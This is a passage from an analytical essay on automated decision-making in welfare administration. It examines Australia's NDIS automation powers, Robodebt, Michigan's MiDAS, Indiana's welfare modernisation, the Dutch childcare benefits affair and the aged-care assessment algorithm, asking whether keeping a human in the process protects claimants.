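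The line it draws is between judgements that officials can turn into fixed rules and judgements that they cannot. Before a program can exercise discretion, make an evaluative judgement or reach a state of satisfaction on the chief executive's behalf, the chief executive has to write down how it must do so, in a document called a standard operating procedure instrument. The Parliament of Australia memorandum then sets out five questions:

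1. Has the chief executive authorised a program to act under this provision of the law?
2. Has the chief executive made an instrument for this kind of judgement?
3. Does the case fit circumstances that the instrument describes?
4. Are those circumstances objective enough for a program to detect?
5. Does the instrument fix the outcome in those circumstances?

If the answer to every question is yes, the program may decide. Otherwise the case goes to a person. In the memorandum's illustration, the decision is always yes in circumstances A to D and always no in circumstances E to H, and an official decides every other case.

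Only the third question is about the individual, and the agency can answer the rest before anyone makes a claim. The test therefore protects individual justice only to the extent that the instrument describes the right circumstances and the program can detect when someone falls outside them. None of the questions is about whether the outcome is good or bad for the person.

One of the memorandum's examples nevertheless matches the compromise exactly. A program could approve a piece of assistive technology if the item is on an approved list, costs less than a set amount and fits the person's plan. If the item fails any of these conditions, the program passes the request to an official instead of refusing it. The agency could design every automated decision this way, but the law does not require it to.

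### A late claim from a hospital patient

Suppose a man who manages his own disability funding pays a support worker $400 for a visit on 7 December 2026. A week later he goes into hospital and stays there until early April. He claims the $400 on 20 April, 134 days after the visit.

Until recently this would not have mattered, because people had two years to claim and few are in hospital that long. According to *Claim time limit starts soon*, a notice from the NDIA, which runs the scheme, the agency's systems were to reject claims more than two years old automatically from October 2025. But since 1 December 2026 the limit has been 90 days, so the man is 44 days late. The law still lets the agency accept his claim if it is satisfied that exceptional circumstances apply and that he claimed within a reasonable period in those circumstances.

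The first two questions in the test are easy to answer. The law lists the provision on claims among those the agency may automate, and we can assume that the chief executive has authorised a program and made an instrument.

The answer to the third question depends on how the instrument is worded. If it requires the program to reject every claim made after 90 days, the man's case fits. The dates are objective and the outcome is fixed, which answers the fourth and fifth questions. The program rejects his claim without anyone learning that he was in hospital.

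That instrument arguably fails the law's own standard. The chief executive may specify only circumstances in which the answer must always be the same, and that answer must be consistent with how the chief executive could decide. Late claims do not always have to be refused, because the law makes an exception. The Parliament of Australia memorandum makes this mistake easy because it describes compliance with the time limit as objectively ascertainable and suitable for automation, without explaining in that passage what the program should do about exceptional circumstances.

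A better rule would have the program reject a late claim only if the claimant gives no reason for the delay. If the man mentions his hospital stay, an official decides his case. Records may confirm the stay, but someone has to judge whether it was exceptional and whether he claimed soon enough after going home.

This still depends on his knowing to mention it. If the claim form asks only for a date and an amount, the claim will contain no explanation. The agency could fix this by adding one question, such as "Did anything stop you from claiming sooner?", and sending everyone who answers yes to an official. Or it could let programs pay on-time claims and have officials consider all the late ones, as supporters of the compromise would prefer.

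The same law deals with hospital patients much better elsewhere. The agency can suspend someone's plan if it cannot reach them, but it must first try at least five times, with three to four months between the first attempt and the last, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Attempts do not count while the person is in hospital or homeless. The legislature wrote this exception into the rule in advance, so nobody has to judge whether a hospital stay is a good enough excuse. A program could apply this rule fairly if it had reliable information about who was in hospital.

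Parliament chose the 90-day limit, but the government justified it with a statistical pattern, so in this respect it resembles the rules derived from data that Cen and Raghavan wrote about. According to the memorandum, claims made after 90 days are disproportionately likely to be ones the scheme should not pay or the agency cannot verify with the participant. Applying the limit therefore means treating the man as suspect partly because of what tends to be true of other late claimants. The agency can be certain that his claim is late without knowing whether he is an exception to the pattern.

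### The government's defence and its critics

The government's main defence is that no real judgement is lost. The Parliament of Australia memorandum says that a person will still decide cases involving "truly discretionary or evaluative circumstances", and that programs will handle only cases in which the facts are clear and any official would reach the same answer. It presents the list of provisions as cautious because the government left out provisions it had not yet worked out how to automate. The government was still considering whether programs should check the age and residence of people who apply to join the scheme.

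The defence also relies on the chief executive being responsible for what programs do. The law treats everything a program does as the chief executive's own action. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that programs do only what the law allows, and must publish a proposed instrument seven days before making it. The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of automated action that turned out to be wrong. When the law already requires a notice of a decision, the notice must mention that a program made it. People keep the rights of review they would have had if an official had decided, although critics fear that other planned rules will narrow what the tribunal can change.

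Brennan and colleagues criticised the bill in May, before parliament amended it. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed programs to make discretionary decisions, and called the approach radical. They objected that parliament cannot veto the instruments, even though they determine which judgements become rules. They also pointed out that an automated decision remains valid even if the chief executive failed to take the required steps. The government replies that people need to be able to rely on the thousands of automated decisions the agency makes each day, and that the courts can still review them.

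They complained that every example in the original memorandum involved rejecting a claim, and that rejections need more human oversight, not less. The later version includes the example about assistive technology, which partly addresses the complaint, but it also keeps the examples of rejections.

Their most practical objection concerns corrections. The chief executive can replace a program's decision with a better one and backdate it, so the man could still get his $400. But the chief executive cannot delegate this power, and if programs mishandled just one in 10,000 of the agency's 660,000 daily claims, there would be 66 decisions a day to correct. The law doesn't oblige the chief executive to consider requests, either, and Brennan and colleagues say that the man would have to approach the chief executive as a "supplicant". Keeping the power at the top of the agency makes it clear who is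 responsible, but the chief executive is very unlikely to hear about the man's case. Brennan and colleagues would let ordinary officials correct programs' decisions.

The government's defence is more convincing for grants than for refusals. The agency can let a program approve a cheap walking frame once it has found some circumstances in which approval is clearly right. If it overlooks something, it loses a little money. It can let a program refuse one only if it is confident that no unlisted fact could have changed the answer, and a mistake leaves the claimant without help they were entitled to. This difference disappears when a law has no exceptions, since a single failed condition is then enough to justify a refusal. But many benefit laws include phrases such as "exceptional circumstances" because legislators knew they could not list every relevant fact.

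### Proposals for a general law

Australia has no general law on automated government decisions. Brennan and colleagues note that by 2024 individual acts contained 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions, often without safeguards. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework. The recommendation included a clear path for people to seek review, according to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The government ended its consultation in January 2025 and published a summary that August.

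*Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government promised the framework in a list of AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge of it. The framework is meant to make decisions fair, accurate and transparent. The announcement came a month before the disability law took effect, so the agency gained its powers to automate before anyone had settled the general rules.

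Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a rival proposal in September. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026), she describes the bill as Australia's first mandatory framework of its kind and says it is meant to prevent another Robodebt. According to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026), a page on a website that tracks parliament, agencies would have to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable, with stronger controls for high-risk uses. The bill would also prevent programs from making discretionary judgements, subject to exceptions.

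Chaney's bill therefore relies mainly on the line between rules and judgements, and it draws that line much more strictly than the disability law does. Brennan and colleagues would also separate harmful decisions from others, by guaranteeing human oversight of the harmful ones. They also want agencies to publish error rates and to tell people when a faulty program has affected their case. The government has not yet chosen between these approaches, and a bill from an independent has little chance without the government's support.

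Under a strict ban on automated discretion, a program could not decide whether the hospital patient's circumstances were exceptional, but it might still reject his claim as late if nobody raised the exception. If a person had to approve every refusal, an official would at least see the claim and could ask why it was late.

### When a grant becomes a debt

A mistaken grant can turn into a debt, but the compromise rests on the assumption that a grant does no harm. If a program wrongly pays someone $80 a week for two years, she may eventually owe $8,320 that she has already spent, which would leave her worse off than an immediate, correct refusal.

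The disability scheme shows how this happens. According to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, the agency cannot check every claim before it pays, so it relies on checks afterwards. Participants must now keep records of their claims for three years. If the agency asks for a record and the participant has not kept it, the whole payment becomes a debt. The quick automated approval is therefore provisional, and the participant bears the risk that the agency will later reverse it.

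abilityNEWS, a disability newsletter, reports that National Legal Aid asked the Senate inquiry to prohibit automation wherever the result is a debt or people cannot have the decision reviewed. One of its lawyers cited a government survey that found problems with about a quarter of the debts it examined. The survey covered a sample and does not show how often future programs would be wrong, but it does suggest that the agency should not treat its own debt calculations as plain facts.

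Parliament then added some protection. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that the agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, and give her 28 days to respond. The agency must then tell her whether it will recover the money, and how and why it reached that decision. A participant without the right kind of record can offer other evidence that she received the support. The agency can also waive debts below $500, up from $200, if they would cost too much to recover.

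These changes give participants reasons and a chance to object, which is what Citron would ask for. A supporter of the compromise would also insist that a person decide whether to recover the money, since a debt is an adverse decision. But that decision would come too late to undo the original mistake. If the agency made the mistake and the recipient could not have known, it would be fairer for the agency to bear the loss. This would also give the agency a better reason to test its program before using it.

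### Delays and silent refusals

If only officials can refuse claims, every claim that the program cannot approve has to wait for an official. Suppose 1,000 such claims arrive each week and the staff can deal with 800. After ten weeks, 2,000 people are waiting, and the newest claimant will wait two and a half weeks before anyone opens her file. Some of these people will qualify, and the compromise will have delayed money that they needed at once.

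An agency under pressure can also refuse people without deciding anything. The amended disability law treats a request for a plan reassessment as refused if the agency does not respond within 90 days. The rule is meant to help people by letting them seek a review instead of waiting indefinitely, but it also means that a request can be refused when neither an official nor a program has considered it. Requiring a person to make every refusal would do little for claimants if an understaffed agency could still refuse them by not responding.

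One remedy is to pay people provisionally while they wait, but those who turn out not to qualify might then owe the money back. A supporter of the compromise could avoid this by letting people keep the provisional payments. That would be expensive, and some people would apply just to receive those payments. The other remedy is to hire enough officials to avoid long waits, which removes part of the saving that made automation attractive.

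### Refusals that need no judgement

The compromise would also make officials spend time on refusals where they have nothing to decide. If the woman from the warehouse has too much in savings and the law makes no exceptions, an official can only confirm the figure. Binns's individual justice does not help her, because no other fact about her could change the result.

She does need a chance to correct the record. Before refusing her, a program could show her the balance it found and ask whether it is right. If she agrees, the program could refuse her straight away and explain when she might qualify. If she disagrees or wants to add something, an official could take over. Officials would then handle only people who might be exceptions or whose facts are in dispute, rather than every refusal. The main risk is that some people will agree to a wrong figure because they are confused or intimidated,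 so the agency would also need to offer help by telephone or in person.

Neither dividing line applies when a government changes people's benefits without making individual decisions. The memorandum lists the renewal of disability plans among the provisions that take effect by operation of law, so the agency does not need the new automation powers to renew a plan. From February 2027, as PWDA explains, a renewal can halve a participant's budget for social and community activities. This resembles a general pension increase, except that it reduces the benefit. The participant can ask for her plan to be reassessed only if her needs or circumstances have changed significantly, and the cut itself does not count as such a change.

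## What happened when staff were removed from benefit decisions

Agencies that removed staff from benefit decisions usually changed the rules, the evidence or the penalties at the same time, often to save money, so it takes some work to tell which change did the harm. A benefit cut that parliament writes into law, for example, affects people whether staff or software administer it. To find out what officials contribute, a government would have to remove them while keeping its rules and data the same, and none seems to have done this.

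### What officials did before Robodebt

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that benefit recipients declared with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. The overview of the Robodebt Royal Commission's final report, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), describes the old procedure. Officials reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing the largest and those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the department required the employer to provide exact pay details before deciding whether to raise a debt.

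Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and ran until late 2019. The department planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and the government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. To achieve this, the department wanted to involve its own staff as little as possible. It sent people the figure their employer had reported and told them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or agreed the figure was right, the software spread it evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

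### How averaging invents a debt

Suppose the woman from the warehouse earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then lost her job. She claimed income support only in the second half and truthfully reported that she had no earnings. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight.

Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Over 26 fortnights, that averages $1,000 each, so the software assumes she earned $1,000 in every fortnight when she actually earned nothing. It calculates her overpayment for each of those fortnights as

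0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $400

Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of $5,200, though she actually owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the total to $5,720.

Suppose another woman earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight all year, claimed the same benefit in the second half and falsely reported no earnings. Her employer also reports $26,000, but she does owe $5,200. Neither software nor an official could tell the two women apart using only the annual figure, just as the bank checks behind South Africa's relief grant cannot reliably distinguish a wage from a loan. The officials who did the job before Robodebt made fewer mistakes of this kind because they asked for better evidence.

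Averaging works only for people whose pay is steady. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission points out in The Conversation that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that they would get help when they had little or no income. Averaging defeated that purpose by treating people as if they had been earning when they were out of work.

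### Moving the burden of proof

Robodebt made recipients responsible for finding payslips, which had been the department's job under the old procedure. The payslips were sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want to ask a former boss for help because they would have to reveal that they had been on benefits.

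Many people never replied. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, but people who had left the benefit system years before had often moved. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to produce most of the debts. By late January 2017, it had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the online system.

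It was also hard to get help. Staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number, and officers had instructions to send people back to the website. People who confirmed their annual earnings online got no warning that the software would average those earnings, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officials used to review in a year.

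The Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one senior official intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that it could not prove a debt.

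The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above what it had hoped to save. Some victims went without food, and some killed themselves.

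### Would officials have stopped it?

The Royal Commission wrote that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But averaging also happened when officials handled the cases. Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department, lists a "Manual Intervention Process" among the versions of Robodebt. In that version, which ran in 2015, officials already relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt when someone did not respond.

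Some staff noticed the problem. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, who wrote in early 2016 that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". Susienka hopes that officials who apply a bad rule will start to question it, as Taylor did, but the department still expanded the scheme later that year.

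Staff did limit how many people the department could pursue. It could send 20,000 letters a week only because nobody had to read the files first. If an official had needed to approve every debt, as supporters of the compromise propose, the department would have harmed people more slowly and might have discovered the mistake before it affected hundreds of thousands of them. But officials instructed to average people's incomes would presumably have approved many of the same debts.

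Robodebt strongly supports the view that automation is wrong when it produces errors or denies people a hearing. The debts were often false, and even people who owed something could not find out how much or why. Robodebt is much weaker evidence that deciding without a person is wrong in itself, because few if any recipients received accurate, well-explained debts that they could easily challenge.

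The scheme also counts against a simple version of the view that removing staff is more respectful. Recipients rarely had to face an official, but the commission found that the scheme made many of them feel like criminals. The accusation was humiliating even when no one delivered it in person, and asking a former employer for payslips could be more embarrassing than talking to a caseworker.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for more face-to-face help and social workers for vulnerable people, published rules that independent experts could examine, a body to monitor automated systems, and time on the front line for senior managers. None of the recommendations would ban automated decisions, so a government could adopt all of these changes and still let a program make the first decision.

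### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan automated the more serious judgement of whether someone had obtained benefits by fraud. Its unemployment agency used a $52 million system called MiDAS to do this from October 2013 to August 2015. A federal appeals court later said that the system sent questionnaires to people with discrepancies in their records and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days. MiDAS also spread a worker's earnings over a three-month period, much as Robodebt spread them over a year.

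Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a discrepancy or an unanswered questionnaire cannot prove. Someone may have misunderstood the form, or the questionnaire may have gone to an online account she stopped checking once she found a job. The state added large fines automatically. The state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person check the system's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan.

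Sources give different error rates. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) gives the best-known figure, 93 per cent, from an initial state review. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) describes a fuller review of 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, which reversed 85 per cent of the accusations. These figures concern only fraud, so they do not show that the agency had paid all of these people the right amount, since an honest mistake can also lead to an overpayment.

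The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that the 85 per cent error rate applied to 40,195 cases that the system decided alone, and that 44 per cent of the accusations were wrong in the other 22,589 cases, where staff had some involvement.

Accusations of fraud were about half as likely to be wrong when staff took part, which is some evidence for requiring a person to make adverse decisions. But nobody assigned the cases at random, and the ones that reached staff may have been different to begin with. Staff were also a very poor safeguard, since 44 per cent of the accusations they took part in were still wrong. They were working with the same system and the same doubtful evidence.

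Besides the $20.8 million in refunds, the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the accusations stopped. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

On Huq's view, a system this inaccurate would clearly violate the right to a well-calibrated decision. Citron would add that people needed a real hearing before the state took their money. Those who object to the absence of a person have a further complaint about Michigan. An accusation of fraud is a moral judgement about someone's character, and it seems worse for a program to send that than a notice about savings. But the falsely accused had so many other grievances that we cannot tell from this case how much this one matters.

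### Indiana without local caseworkers

Indiana provides better evidence on what happens when staff are removed, because researchers could compare counties that had lost them with counties that had not yet. In 2007 the state began moving food stamps (SNAP), cash assistance for poor families (TANF) and Medicaid to online forms and call centres under a contract with IBM. The change reached 59 of the state's 92 counties in stages before the state abandoned it in 2009.

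Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used these stages to estimate the effect. In essence, they subtracted the change in enrolment in counties that had not switched from the change over the same months in counties that had. For example, if a recession raised enrolment by 5 per cent in counties that kept caseworkers, while enrolment fell by 10 per cent in counties with the new system, the estimated effect would be a loss of 15 percentage points, since enrolment would probably have risen without the change. Comparing enrolment only before and after the switch would miss a third of that loss.

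Using records on nearly 3 million recipients, the researchers found that one year after the change, enrolment was 15 per cent lower in food stamps, 24 per cent lower in cash assistance and 4 per cent lower in Medicaid than it would otherwise have been. Poorer counties and those that switched earlier had larger declines.

These numbers are more informative than the rise in refusals that critics of the Indiana system often cite, because a statewide change in the rules would have affected both groups of counties. However, they measure the combined effect of everything that came with the new system, including its almost complete intolerance of mistakes on forms and its requirement that people submit all their documents again. The Becker Friedman Institute, which published a summary of the research, attributes the declines to these stricter standards, the lack of personal help from caseworkers,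 and delays and technical faults at overwhelmed call centres.

Differences between the programmes help separate these causes. All three lost their local caseworkers, but cash assistance shrank six times as much as Medicaid. Wu and Meyer attribute most of this variation to how hard it was for people to prove again that they still qualified. Losing a caseworker therefore seems to have done much more harm where people had to complete a lot of paperwork and so needed more help.

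People who lost existing benefits under the new system tended to be needier, while those who failed to get onto a programme tended to be less needy. A study of only the average recipient could have missed both effects. The fall in Medicaid enrolment largely persisted after the state abandoned the system, perhaps because some people had given up on applying.

Indiana's system was only partly automated. Federal rules required public employees to make the final decisions on food stamps and Medicaid, and call-centre workers handled much of the rest. A requirement that only a person may refuse a claim would therefore have made little difference. Claimants no longer had someone who could tell them, before the decision, that a page was missing. This is a problem for the compromise, because claimants may need a person before the point of refusal.

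Indiana's system took away caseworkers' help but still left claimants with the paperwork. People who think claimants are better off without officials can point out that this replacement was unusually bad. A website that accepted small mistakes and already had claimants' documents might have spared them both the paperwork and dealing with a caseworker.

### Cutting staff without replacing them

A government can also cut staff and leave the remaining officials to do the same work. In September 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development published a review of errors that had led it to underpay thousands of people. The Public Service Association's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), citing that review, reports that the ministry wrongly cut the benefits of 14,450 people because of a backlog that built up while staff were implementing new laws. Another 6,270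 pensioners missed out on winter energy payments because of mistakes in rushed legislation.

The association is a trade union whose members' jobs are at stake, and it blames the government for cutting more than 700 roles, almost a tenth of the ministry's workforce. The union's quotations from the review support its point about workload, but new legislation also created much of the work. Automation played a smaller part. The ministry's automated emails warning people that their payments would stop led more of them to contact staff who were already too busy.

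This is a problem for anyone who defends human decisions without saying how many staff the agency should employ. A good program could have processed the backlog and protected these people's incomes. A claimant with no savings may reasonably prefer a program to an official who will not open the file for six weeks.

### A discretion the software did not have

In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers receive demerits for failures such as missing an appointment. After enough demerits, an official decides whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse for the latest failure. Until April 2022, if there was no reasonable excuse, the law required the agency to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", partly to avoid pointless penalties, such as when someone misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

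Nobody changed the software after the amendment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that the system went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and that officials did not consider whether cancellation was the right response. The employment department told the Ombudsman that it had planned no changes because it had understood the amendment as a better description of existing practice. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people before the department paused them in July 2024.

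The law required decisions on whether the jobseeker had an excuse and, if not, whether losing the payment was an appropriate penalty. An official considered the first question in each case, but nobody considered the second. Checking only whether a human was involved would not have revealed this omission.

The department decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if officials had used their discretion lawfully. By December 2025, the department had recommended compensation for 651 people, just over two-thirds of those affected, at an average of about A$1,440 each, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The reviewers knew that the original decisions were unlawful, and they may have judged cases differently from an official deciding at the time. But if they were even roughly right, an official's lawful use of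 discretion would have changed the result for most of these people.

The case is the best support so far for the distinction between rules and judgements. Even if every recorded failure had been real and the software had worked exactly as its programmers intended, the cancellations would still have been unlawful. The case also gives some support to Susienka, because the law required someone to consider how the penalty would affect the particular person, and nobody did.

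The jobseekers lost a lot of money relative to what they had. When their payments were cancelled, they went at least four weeks without income support and then had to apply again. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but 16 per cent of people using the employment service. Nearly a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness, a mental illness or difficulty reading.

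The Ombudsman's second investigation also found many human errors. Private companies employ most of the staff who record missed obligations. Between April 2022 and July 2024, government officials investigated 18,170 of these reports about jobseekers already at risk of penalties, and rejected 27 per cent of them after talking to the person. The most common reasons were that a medical condition had prevented the jobseeker from complying or that they had been confused about the requirement.

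The companies' staff dealt with these jobseekers regularly and still got many cases wrong. A second official often corrected the mistakes by asking the jobseeker what had happened, but at this stage the software had usually suspended the person's payment before that conversation. The Ombudsman recommended giving people five days to explain before a suspension, which is in the spirit of *Goldberg* and does not require removing the software.

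### Pension errors that staff could not see

Officials who check automated decisions need some way to tell that a result is wrong. The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Age Pension* (2026) shows that this had become hard for the staff who administer Australia's pensions. An update in June 2010 introduced an error into the pension calculation that went undetected for years. iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules* quotes the audit's finding that staff are "trained to trust system calculations". They received little training in working out a pension by hand, and the agency had neither a process for checking the system's calculations independently nor a document listing the rules the system applied.

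This error accounts for only part of the A$5 billion in inaccurate payments that the auditors estimated over three years. According to Accounting Times' *Services Australia blundered $5bn in pension payments in 3 years, audit finds* (2026), almost three-quarters of that sum came from assets that pensioners had not declared or had declared incorrectly. Neither a program nor an official can calculate the right pension from incorrect information about assets, although an official might sometimes think to ask about a house that a pensioner forgot to declare.

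The pension system illustrates why Citron wants audit trails. If staff cannot reconstruct a calculation, requiring one of them to approve it does very little to protect the pensioner. The errors also count against the view that a respectful system is one in which claimants never have to deal with anyone. A pensioner who is underpaid by $20 a fortnight may feel well treated because she does not know that anything is wrong.

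### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Families in the Netherlands were badly harmed even though officials stayed in the process. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit and checks afterwards whether they qualified. Over more than a decade, it wrongly demanded large repayments from tens of thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

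The authority's biased risk model was partly to blame, because it helped choose which parents to investigate. But officials then examined the files, asked for documents, stopped payments and demanded the money back. According to Amnesty International, the model gave them no reasons for a high score, so they knew that a family was under suspicion but not why. In Arkansas, too, nurses still assessed disabled people, while an algorithm set how many hours of home care each person received.

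Much of the damage came from a rule that did not depend on software. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, officials reclaimed the whole benefit. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 for the year, of which the benefit covered €10,000. If she could prove she had paid the provider €11,800 but had lost the receipt for the last €200, this "all or nothing" approach required her to repay the full €10,000. If the authority also decided she had been grossly negligent, it could refuse to let her repay in affordable instalments.

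In Susienka's view, these officials failed in a duty that a program could not have had. They may have, but that was little use to the parents. People had considered their cases, sometimes for years, and had still treated them as cheats. Anyone who thinks a human decision is inherently more respectful has to explain what these families gained from having one. The affair also supports people who would rather avoid officials, but only partly, because the software added bias too.

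It is also a serious problem for the compromise. Officials made the adverse decisions, as the compromise's supporters recommend, and the parents could take them to court, but for years the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach. In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Like Colleen Taylor in Australia, she understood the problem but lacked the power to fix it.

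People eventually changed the rule. In October 2019 the court decided that the existing law allowed the authority to reduce the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent could not prove. Critics of automation fear losing this kind of legal development. But if a program had applied the proportional rule from the start, this mother would have owed about €167.

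## Does a person in the process change the outcome?

The lawyer at the Dutch tax authority who thought the parents deserved compensation could not give it to them. Staff in some automated benefit systems are in a similar position. They meet the claimant, ask the questions and sign the decision, but have no power to change the result. Other staff can change it but seldom do. Both kinds of staff would satisfy a law that only requires a human in the loop.

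### Assessors who must accept the result

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for nursing, cleaning, meals and other help so that older people can stay at home. It has eight levels of ongoing funding, worth roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and an algorithm then chooses the level. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an assessment can take three hours when someone has complex needs, and assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by telephone.

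The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User guide* (2026) is more than 400 pages long. Assessors record whether the person can walk, climb stairs, shower, dress, cook and handle money, who helps with these tasks, and whether that help is enough. Some answers lead to standard clinical tests of memory, mood, mobility or incontinence. The tool also covers loneliness, carers and the state of the garden, and many sections have a box for the assessor's own notes.

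Internal papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law explain how the algorithm uses the answers. It considers:

1. what the person can and cannot do;
2. how well the help they already have meets their needs;
3. "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

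The government's published rules set out the first two steps, but in October 2025 an official noted that they did not include the regression equations used for the third. The national audit office, ANAO, describes the IAT as a rules-based algorithm, but the use of regression equations suggests that it also has a statistical element.

Suppose an 84-year-old widower has Parkinson's disease. He can shower alone on most mornings, but on bad ones he falls. His daughter comes three times a week and is close to giving up. The assessor has to choose the options that fit him best, and can describe the bad mornings and the daughter's exhaustion in the notes. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told a Senate inquiry that the algorithm does not use these notes. The assessor uses them to write a support plan, which recommends services after the algorithm has set the amount of funding.

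If the algorithm puts someone at level 3 and the assessor thinks he needs level 5, she has to accept level 3. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had been promised clinical judgement over the algorithm's results, and that an adviser who helped design the tool thought the final version betrayed the design group's intentions. Just before the programme launched in November 2025, the department told assessment organisations that staff could override the tool only to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care. It said it would monitor overrides and raise any made for other reasons with the organisations, at first in a "supportive and educational" way.

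The department's legal reason is section 81-10 of the aged care rules, which sets criteria for each level. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026), a member of the committee that scrutinised the rules, objected that the section does not mention overriding assessments and that nobody had suggested to the committee that the rules would ban it. The department's reading is still plausible, since a rule that places a person at level 3 leaves an official no freedom to choose level 5. But Scarr's complaint shows how a legislature can remove professional judgement without noticing, because a list of criteria does not look like a ban.

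### What the assessor contributes

At the inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked what purpose the official who signs the decision serves if she can't change it. Atkinson replied that the official checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, similarly told parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", as HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) reports.

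The assessor's answer on whether the widower showers alone or needs help could move him up or down a level. But she can influence the result only through the options on the form, and the daughter's exhaustion may not fit any of them.

An assessor who thinks the result is wrong can go back to the answers. The government has since added a way to edit assessments and another to escalate complex cases. Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. Editing works well if the assessor ticked the wrong box. But if every answer is true and the level still seems too low, she can help the widower only by exaggerating, much as caseworkers in Ontario resorted to subterfuge to get fair results from their software. An open override with a written reason would be more honest and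 would show the department where its tool fails. An exaggerated answer hides the fault and gives the department false data for the next version.

The IAT is only partly automated, because a person considers each applicant before the decision. The widower may get more attention than most benefit claimants do. But Susienka would probably compare the widower's assessor to the judge who reads out a sentence that software chose. The assessor may fully understand what level 3 will mean for him, but she cannot endorse it as her own judgement if she thinks it is wrong.

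The assessor may still be blamed for a bad result. The independent MP Monique Ryan accused the department of holding assessors responsible for such results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The department also forbids them to correct the results, and the article criticises this as inconsistent. This would make the assessors what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called moral crumple zones, people who are blamed for the failures of an automated system they have little control over.

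### How often the tool is wrong

Nobody has established how often the IAT gives people the wrong level. Liao reports 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old arrangements. The department had finalised 606 of the 989. It changed 132 decisions and confirmed 92, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and 102 had no legal standing. These figures leave 65 finalised requests unexplained. The department changed the result in about 59 per cent of the cases it decided on the merits.

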